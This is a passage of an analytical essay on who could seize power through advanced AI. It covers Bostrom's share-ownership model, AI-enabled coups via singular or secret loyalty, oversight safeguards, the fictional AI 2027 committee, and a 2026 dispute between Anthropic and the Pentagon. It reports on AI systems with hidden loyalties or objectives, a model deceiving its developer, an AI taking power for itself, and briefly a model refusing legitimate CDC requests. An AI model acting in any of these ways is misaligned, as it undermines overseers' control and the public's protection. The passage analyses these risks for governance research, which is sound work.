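Bostrom would rely on property law instead of a new treaty. In his Open Global Investment model, private companies develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. Chinese investors could invest too, though a company might cap any one country's holding at, say, 20 per cent. Bostrom presents the model as an improved version of the present system, and says he has no great confidence in it.

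He hopes that investors would defend the company against seizure. If American senators, European pension funds and Gulf monarchies all owned shares, a president who wanted to nationalise the company would face opposition from powerful people at home and abroad. Rivals would also have less reason to sabotage it, because they would share the profits.

Bostrom thinks American courts protect property more reliably than they enforce treaties. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue, but Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. His examples of broken promises include the end of the wartime agreements with Britain and the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. The US Army took the hills within a decade, after prospectors found gold, and the Supreme Court did not rule the taking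 illegal until 1980. Bostrom admits that property rights have failed too, as when Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses during their wartime internment.

The two designs share some safeguards, and a determined host government might get round all of them.

| Safeguard | Which design | How the host might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority votes | Intelsat for AGI | Ignore the vote |
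| Shared switches in data centres | Both | Remove the switches or build new data centres |
| Divided and encrypted weights | Intelsat for AGI | Keep a secret copy while the model is running |
| Data centres in other countries | Both | Develop better models at home until the foreign sites matter less |
| Constitutional property rights | Open Global Investment | Use emergency powers, or defy the courts |

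Each of these steps would take time and alert the other members, so the safeguards would be most useful before superiority became decisive. The safeguards could also create new dangers. A small ally with access to a switch would be a likely target for threats, and storing weights in many countries would give thieves more places to steal them from.

Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than a purely American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He compares Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality on which 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and share ownership is still extremely unequal. Almost half of the world's wealth belongs to the richest 1 per cent, and people who own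 no shares would have no vote in the company. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view had made a catastrophe more likely. Another replied that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily without confiscating them.

Open investment would do more to protect foreigners' profits than their access to the technology. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of the best AI for security reasons, and that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, owning shares in the company would not have given a foreign investor the right to use them.

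## Who could seize power inside a national project

The international designs from Forethought and Bostrom mostly aim to protect foreigners from the country that hosts the most advanced AI, but that country's own citizens need protection too. A national project would put the country's best AI under one chain of command, and a president, a security chief or a senior engineer might use it against the institutions that should control them. The fifth premise in the case for dominance is that power inside the leading state stays accountable, which depends on whether those institutions could stop them.

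### An old safeguard: people who refuse

Anyone trying to take over a state illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to keep offices running, and enough other people to keep working. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence spreads power through society, even under a dictatorship. Advanced AI could end this dependence by doing the work of people who might refuse.

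In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public reaction forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. A refusal can therefore help check a leader even when it does not block the order, because it alerts others.

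The number of people involved matters a great deal. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of n people, and each has an independent chance p of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, the chance of at least one refusal is 99.4 per cent when the order needs 100 people and 23 per cent when it needs five. The real chances are lower because conspirators choose people they trust, but the calculation illustrates Amodei's worry about too few "fingers on the button". A million copies of one AI model count as roughly one person in this calculation, because copies with the same training tend to respond to an order in the same way. Whoever decides how the model responds therefore largely decides for all of them.

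Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI by 2030, if AI were as efficient as the human brain. They divide the computing power that Epoch AI's projections imply for that company, about 10²³ calculations per second, by estimates for the brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Even the low figure is close to the number of Americans on active military duty, about 1.3 million. Software alone could replace analysts, lawyers and programmers, but replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of reliable robots, so government offices would probably lose the check that human staff provide before armies did.

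Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make it easier to seize power:

- Singular loyalty: AI staff openly obey one leader instead of the law or their institution.
- Secret loyalty: AI appears to serve its institution but works for someone else.
- Exclusive access: a few people have much better AI than everyone else.

AI systems could end up loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. Suppose war seems close and a president insists that military AI must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers might train the system to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, and nobody would know which it would follow until the two conflicted.

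All three dangers require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armed forces use AI widely. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could give people the opportunity to seize power, but they don't estimate how many would want to. Their argument rests on reasoning about what AI could do, since no one has yet used AI to overthrow a government.

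### Access, authority and visibility

Three groups inside a national project would have very different opportunities.

| Group | Access to the AI | Legal authority | Who could notice an abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Indirect, through the people who run the project | Commands the armed forces and chooses the project's leaders | Congress, courts and the press, unless secrecy keeps them out |
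| Security officials | Control of the site, the clearances and much of the monitoring | Delegated by the head of government | A few colleagues and overseers with clearances |
| Company executives and staff | Direct control of training and daily operation | Contracts and company rank | Colleagues who understand the work, and the project's monitors |

A president has the most authority but would need other people to operate the AI. He could demand access on national security grounds, and staff would find it hard to refuse. He could also abuse powers he already has. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often don't use their legal powers fully, because investigations and prosecutions take so many people. Cheap AI labour could let a president enforce minor laws against all his opponents while ignoring the same offences by his supporters.

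Security officials have less authority but would be harder to watch. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who oversaw a superintelligence project for four years might have more power than any leader in history, although nobody had chosen them with that responsibility in mind. Officials protecting the project from Chinese spies could also influence which members of Congress learned about its work and how much they learned.

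Company staff would understand the systems best. Today, many researchers need access to powerful models to do their jobs, so they could witness any misuse. Once AI does the research, executives could manage without most of these people, which would shift power from ordinary engineers to their bosses. One researcher told Harris and Harris that the group with access to OpenAI's most secret work might eventually shrink to a single executive.

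As long as these groups remain separate, each needs the others. The president needs the engineers to run the models, and the engineers have no authority over the army or the police. Davidson and colleagues give a fictional example in which one person has both political authority and control of the models. The government gives a project director very broad powers, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. Nobody outside the project knows enough to check his systems.

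### A president or a chief executive?

Aschenbrenner thinks a government chain of command would be much safer than a private one. In *Situational Awareness* he considers it quite plausible that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The executive would not need employees to cooperate, he adds, because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments, by contrast, have long experience of controlling dangerous weapons. He argues that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that the country did not deal with that danger by letting many companies own nuclear arsenals.

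The military does not seize power partly because so many of its members would refuse to take part. Aschenbrenner includes generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards he trusts. But if automation removes employees as a check on a chief executive, it could also remove officers and soldiers as a check on a president. His comparison assumes that the company has been automated and the government has not. A government would still have elections and courts, which is an important advantage over a company, but court rulings would constrain a president less if AI loyal to the president had replaced the people who enforce them.

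Harris and Harris believe that America's checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". They apply this to private laboratories as much as to a national project. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the board's function was to pretend to oversee the company, though some current employees disagreed. Their view of the constitutional checks is a judgement that nobody can test before superintelligence exists.

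The nuclear chain of command is one possible model for controlling a national AI project. An officer in charge of a nuclear weapon has few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch. Someone with a superintelligent AI could ask it for almost anything, so it would be much harder to decide in advance which requests need approval. The nuclear system is still a useful example of delegation. In some circumstances, commanders can launch without waiting for the president, subject to additional checks. A project could similarly let its staff respond to a cyberattack at once but require an elected official to approve larger decisions.

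Secrecy makes oversight harder. Harris and Harris want to keep the group in control small so that China does not learn its plans, but a small group has fewer people who might object. During the Manhattan Project, most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, and Vice President Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner says the United States probably should not repeat this.

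Harris and Harris suggest several ways to keep overseers informed:

- Overseers should talk directly and constantly to researchers. Officials and laboratory staff both complained to them that company policy teams filtered what the government heard.
- Researchers should have legal protection when they report problems, and a duty to report them.
- Nobody should be able to use a highly persuasive model alone.

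They want these rules in place before the project has powerful AI, because by then a few people could already have corrupted the project.

Harris and Harris do not conclude that companies should keep control. Aschenbrenner makes a strong case against giving a chief executive this power, but a much weaker case that existing institutions could restrain a president who had it. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on a project would function.

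### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think it is very unclear which is better overall, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A single project would probably reduce the competitive pressure on Western developers to neglect safety. The benefit might be modest, since regulation could also slow competing companies, and competition sometimes helps safety by encouraging companies to examine each other's systems. A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause. But China might respond with its own central project, and a government that had justified its project as a race against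 China would find it politically difficult to stop.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. The government could protect one project better than several, but one project would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has the most resources and would try hardest. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not provide strong security for several companies, though they say they are not experts.

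Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With only one project, they argue, no competitor would have the expertise to detect wrongdoing, and the project would not need to sell its best models to keep its customers. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president can pay close attention to only a limited number of projects. The government could give the project formal checks, but the project's leaders could later drop them. Market pressure is harder to escape, because a company that refuses to sell good models loses business. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

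Forethought lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow competing companies, or only a single project might be secure enough. The danger of losing control of AI might also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent could reasonably prefer one cautious project to five companies each taking their own risks.

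Competitors can check each other only while their capabilities are similar. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company four months behind might then be unable to understand the leader's models, let alone audit them. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026 and gives the leading company two rivals only a month behind. Rivals that close would have a much better chance of detecting an abuse.

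Hadshar and Davidson also consider compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Without a central project, the government could require the leading company to sell the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Either arrangement would limit the gap between the leader and everyone else, if someone could enforce it.

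### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025 and written by members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, shows how a merged project might divide power. In the story, a company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, and its oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the alternative ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

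OpenBrain now needs to protect its lead over China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The other companies' leaders cooperate in return for concessions, including a role in the new project.

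The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. It adopts four main rules:

- The full committee must approve changes to the specification, the document that describes how the models should behave.
- An order approved by the committee takes priority over one from a project leader, which takes priority over one from anyone else.
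- Models should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models.
- All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of how everyone in the project uses the models.

Executives and officials on the committee can check each other. If every member has to approve a change and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an improper one, the chance of at least one refusal is 40 per cent on a committee of 10 and 64 per cent on a committee of 20. The logs make it difficult for one member to use AI secretly against the others. But none of these rules allows Congress, a court or voters to overrule the committee.

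Before the rules are in place, a few insiders fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies or the AI might betray them, and partly because OpenBrain has switched to models that reason in readable English, which gives researchers a good chance of spotting a hidden loyalty. The committee's rules depend heavily on researchers being able to read that reasoning. Without it, the logs would record what a model had told each user but might not reveal whom it was serving.

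In one ending of AI 2027, according to its summary, the project builds a superintelligence that is loyal to senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity". The rules prevent any one person from taking control, but a committee of 10 to 20 people gains it instead. In a passage quoted in *AI 202X*, a LessWrong post, the members wonder whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself. AI 2027 does not endorse many of the actions in this ending and describes its technical assumptions as optimistic.

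The story helps identify missing safeguards, though it cannot show how likely any of this is. The committee would have been safer if an outside body could overrule it and competitors could examine its models, but the president's merger had removed the competitors. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, which is almost the opposite of the merger in the story.

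### Which safeguards restrain whom

The table gives a rough judgement of how well four safeguards would work against each group.

| Safeguard | Head of government | Security officials | Company insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split authority | Strong only if the president cannot dismiss the other decision-makers | Strong | Strong if separate teams handle different stages of development |
| Congress and the courts | Strong while officials obey them | Moderate, because secrecy hides much of the work | Weak without technical experts |
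| Logs and audits | Weak if the auditors answer to the president | Moderate | Strong if auditors can see training data and code |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Strong if the president cannot have them retrained | Strong under the same condition | Weak against people who can alter the models |

Split authority means that no one can make a dangerous decision alone. Davidson and colleagues want to ensure that nobody commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. These checks would do little to restrain a president who could replace anyone who objected with someone more obedient, so Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature might have to approve appointments and dismissals for the project's top positions. Inside the laboratory, separate teams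 could write the specification, prepare the training data, and train the model, so that an insider would need help from other teams.

Congress can demand information, withhold funding and change the law, and courts can declare an order illegal. Both need people who understand the technology and have permission to see it. Davidson and colleagues recommend informing several legislators from every major party, so that the president's allies are not the only ones who know. Courts usually act after someone brings a case, which may be too slow if the project's abilities change every week.

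Logs and audits matter most for catching technical insiders. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor who sees only the finished model may therefore give false reassurance. A single project would also probably use its own AI to help audit its models, and that AI might have the same hidden loyalty. Auditors would ideally use AI from an independent developer, but if the project were fully centralised, no independent developer would have AI of comparable ability.

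Models that refuse unlawful orders would partly make up for automation removing people who might have refused them. A well-trained model might be more reliable than frightened officials. But in a constitutional crisis, the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what is lawful, and false information could mislead a model about outside events. Some steps towards a seizure of power may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues therefore want separate rules against models helping anyone create secret loyalties or get around a project's security.

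Laboratory staff would be harder to restrain through a model's refusals. They often work with versions that have few safeguards, and any further training could remove the refusals. Refusals would work better against a president who can give orders but can't retrain the model himself. A project would also need audits to catch misuse by people who could retrain it.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect obstacles could prevent most attempts. They also argue that leaders should support safeguards now because no leader knows who will be in a position to take over later. This second argument is most persuasive before any company or official has a commanding position.

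Even an ambitious leader has a selfish reason to be careful about using AI to seize power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that such a leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. This would give an AI with different goals a chance to take power for itself.

### What centralisation does to the opportunity

A national project would give officials more opportunity to seize power. A president who wants to misuse private AI today has to persuade or force a company to cooperate, and the company has its own lawyers, contracts and staff. The government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. In a government-controlled project, the supplier would no longer be independent, so those terms would offer little protection. Security officials would gain direct influence over the systems and over who may inspect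 them.

A national project could also make seizing power harder in some ways. Congress would have to fund a large project and could attach conditions, such as Senate confirmation for its leaders. A dishonest official would have more executives to approach if several companies were building advanced AI instead, but an executive who agreed would control only one of several comparable systems, and the other companies could expose or resist what the official was doing. A national project would add least to the opportunity to seize power if Congress, the courts and outside auditors could inspect it without the president's permission.

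Private insiders' chances of seizing power depend on whether they keep their access. A project with strict vetting, constant monitoring and separate teams would give less opportunity to most engineers, and to chief executives, who would no longer have sole command of their own models. There would also be fewer groups of insiders, since one project would replace several companies.

The executives and technical leaders still in charge of the models could have a greater opportunity to seize power than before centralisation. They would work with most of the country's AI computing power, the armed forces might depend on their models alone, and no competitor could check those models for hidden loyalties. Centralisation would probably reduce the number of insiders who could seize power, but make each remaining one more dangerous unless independent auditors could examine their work.

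## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys AI from a private company has to accept the company's terms or find another supplier, which gives the company a modest check on what officials can do. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government fought over whether Anthropic could keep that check. Anthropic was an unlikely opponent because Amodei wants democracies to have military superiority in AI and, by his account, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

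### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the public one, so officials could use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

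In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, kept exchanging drafts in polite emails.

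The Pentagon became more suspicious because of a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael later said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. The record does not show whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

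On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one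 implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential.

### The ban

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with the company. Those terms would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as writing advertisements.

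The formal documents followed on 3 March. They relied mainly on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next morning he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic expected the full ban to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, many times what the Pentagon contract was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it. The government's main leverage was therefore its influence over everyone else who did business with Anthropic.

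The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban, and the terms may have included some protection. The California court describes a leaked memo in which Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". If that report is right, OpenAI accepted a broad clause and relied on technical safeguards, whereas Anthropic insisted on written prohibitions. Amodei was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

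Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers. They filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to challenge it in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
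|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Position in early December | A permanent injunction blocks this designation | This designation remains in force |

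Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled in August that they violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

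The appeals court in Washington decided the narrower question of whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating how the product works, and he held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company did so "with noble intentions". He also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

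The courts disagreed less about the technology than it appears from their rulings. Lin accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. By November the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could do so, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority in Washington thought it was enough that Anthropic trains each model before delivery and could supply new versions.

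The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Katsas's explanation fits the narrow exclusion reasonably well, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the clause. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business. In an ordinary contract disagreement, the Pentagon would have bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

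Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She also thought contractors would now have to accept the government's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

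On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December. Until the court decides, contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

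### The case for the government

Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do. Nobody elected Amodei, and if his company can forbid a lawful use because it thinks the law is too permissive, it has replaced Congress's judgement with its own. Every other supplier could claim the same right, and officers would have to plan operations around the ethical policies of a dozen companies.

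The military also needs to know that its equipment will work. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its restrictions into the model. Unlike a missile, a model can refuse instructions, and its user may not know in advance which ones it will refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells a critical system and then "reserves control over lawful military uses".

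The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told those present that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. If that is accurate, an executive might have had to decide during an operation whether soldiers could use their own software. The offer was meant to make the prohibitions more flexible, but an outright ban would have interfered less with command because officers could have planned around it.

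The government weakened its case by overstating it. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, but RedState lists it among the uses the company had allowed. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. If the danger is that a model might contain hidden restrictions, OpenAI's models pose the same danger.

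### The case for the company

Anthropic argued that a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not rule out mass surveillance with AI. Amodei had warned in January that existing law might not prevent it, and he gave an example in his February statement. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them automatically for the whole population. By refusing, he followed his own rule against uses of AI that make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

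The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because military policy and existing law already covered Anthropic's concerns. But the executive can change many of its own policies on its own authority, while it needs the other party's consent to change a contract. If officials never intended to use Claude for mass surveillance, the written prohibition would have had little practical effect on them. They could still reasonably object to needing a company's permission, but in that case the dispute was more about authority than about any planned use.

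Anthropic's objection on weapons was one that any manufacturer could make about its product's faults, as when an engine maker says its engine is unsafe above a certain speed. Such a warning is not an attempt to control the military. The objection will no longer apply once the models are reliable enough, and Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them so. His objection to surveillance doesn't depend on reliability, so it is closer to a political position, and critics can fairly say that if the law is outdated, legislators should change it.

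Anthropic could justify declining the work without winning that argument. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose other contractors and promised a smooth handover. Hegseth himself had said there were many other vendors. When a company withholds its product but others sell a substitute, the government can still act and Congress can still change the law.

### Refusing, restricting and directing

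Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. This accusation combines three powers that a supplier might have.

Refusing to sell is the least threatening option. Lin and Thayer disagreed about almost everything else, but both accepted that either party could walk away from the other. Refusal gives a company power over the state only if no comparable product exists. The threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have removed the right to refuse by compelling Anthropic to supply its models on the government's terms.

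Restricting use after a sale gives the company more power, and how much depends on the method. A contract term is fairly weak when the supplier can't see what its customer does, as Anthropic could not. Refusals trained into a model are stronger because they work without anyone enforcing them. For example, the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Requiring live approval is stronger still because the company decides individual cases. All of these are partial vetoes, since they restrict only one tool and the government remains free to do the same thing another way.

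Directing use means deciding what the military does, such as which target to strike or whom to watch. Only directing use amounts by itself to private control over the state. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and neither the prohibitions nor the disputed telephone call would have let the company give the military orders. An instruction hidden in a model would also be a way of directing use, but that danger comes from insiders who conceal what they do, and Anthropic had published its restrictions.

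A supplier's restrictions could give it something like control if the government depended on it alone. The Pentagon was partly in that position for a few months. It needed time to remove Claude from its systems, and American forces relied heavily on Claude for targeting in the Iran war despite the dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. A supplier able to switch off its models remotely would have had great leverage then. Anthropic could not do this and had promised to keep supplying Claude during any transition.

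### How strong each side was

The government could do Anthropic serious damage quickly. Agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's post, before the Pentagon had completed the paperwork. Yet nine months of pressure did not make Anthropic accept the clause. Courts blocked the broadest measures, and investors continued to back the company. Its share listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials were discussing cooperation on the company's Mythos model while the government was defending the ban in court.

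Anthropic kept its own terms, but this did not protect the public from the uses it feared. If OpenAI and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause without equivalent limits, the Pentagon can do with their models what Anthropic would not allow with Claude. One company's refusal can delay an abuse and draw attention to it, as Anthropic's did, but preventing one takes a law or a common position among suppliers. The ruling in Washington makes a common position harder to maintain, since any American supplier that builds in similar restrictions now risks the same designation.

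The outcome depended on neither side having decisive superiority. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because competitors had models good enough to replace Claude. Anthropic could risk refusing because the government was a small part of its business and officials still obeyed judges. A company with the only superintelligent model could have made its refusal very hard to resist, while a president with a comparable system of his own would not have needed to negotiate. The dispute does not show whether courts, contracts or competitors would restrain a company or president with that much power.

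## Does the case for a dominant state also support a dominant company?

If a democracy may take a commanding lead in AI because someone will take that lead and the democracy's rivals would use it worse, the head of an AI company could make much the same argument for the company. That argument could make a private takeover easier to justify without making it more likely, since most people who had a good argument for seizing power would still never try. People also sometimes act on bad arguments, so a takeover could become more likely even if the argument doesn't justify it.

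The case for a dominant state does very little to justify a dominant company, because it relies on elections, courts and lawful force, which a company cannot supply. Talk of a benevolent dominant state may still encourage some insiders to seek dominance for their company, but state oversight may stop them. There is little direct evidence about which effect is larger.

### The argument with a company in place of a democracy

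The five premises of the case for dominance are mostly predictions. The accompanying moral argument makes six claims, and we can test whether they also support a dominant company by replacing "a democracy" with "our company" in each one.

| Claim | A democracy | "Our company" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will dominate advanced AI | True if a short lead becomes decisive | True under the same condition |
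| Better us than them | Outsiders can compare it with autocracies | Mostly the company's own opinion of its rivals |
| Time is short | As true as the forecasts behind it | Equally true |
| Voters can remove us | Yes, while elections stay fair | No |
| Courts can overrule us | Yes, while officials obey them | Only while the state is stronger than the company |
| The law lets us use force | Yes, within limits | No |

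The claims about inevitability, better character and urgency apply almost as well to a company as to a state, and people at AI companies already use versions of them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He was explaining why he thought stopping was futile, not asking for power. His statement also weakens the claim that someone will dominate, because if several companies can build the same system at nearly the same time, none will dominate unless a very short lead is decisive.

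In September he told CNN that if "we go too slow", the "wrong people will be in charge of the technology", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'* He seems to have meant authoritarian governments, but an executive could say the same about a competitor or a president. Some insiders may sincerely believe that their company is the best available, but the best available company could still be unfit to rule. By Amodei's account, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, called it the most responsible company. But Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly.

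Dario Amodei has already cited urgency as a reason to delay legislators' input. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a February interview about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Amodei was open to giving representative government some input, but not yet, "because the legislative process is so slow". Advice on a company document is a small matter compared with governing a country, but the same reasoning becomes more dangerous as the decisions get larger, because it implies that Congress is also too slow to restrain an AI company.

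The case for a dominant democracy fails most clearly for a company because the public doesn't elect the company's leaders. Shareholders can replace a chief executive, but customers can leave only if there is a comparable product, and a dominant company would by definition have no comparable rival. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution. Obsolete objects that the company alone decides whether and how to use such advice, and that nobody voted on building this kind of AI. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, which would apply to most technologies, and an elected Congress could have forbidden this one.

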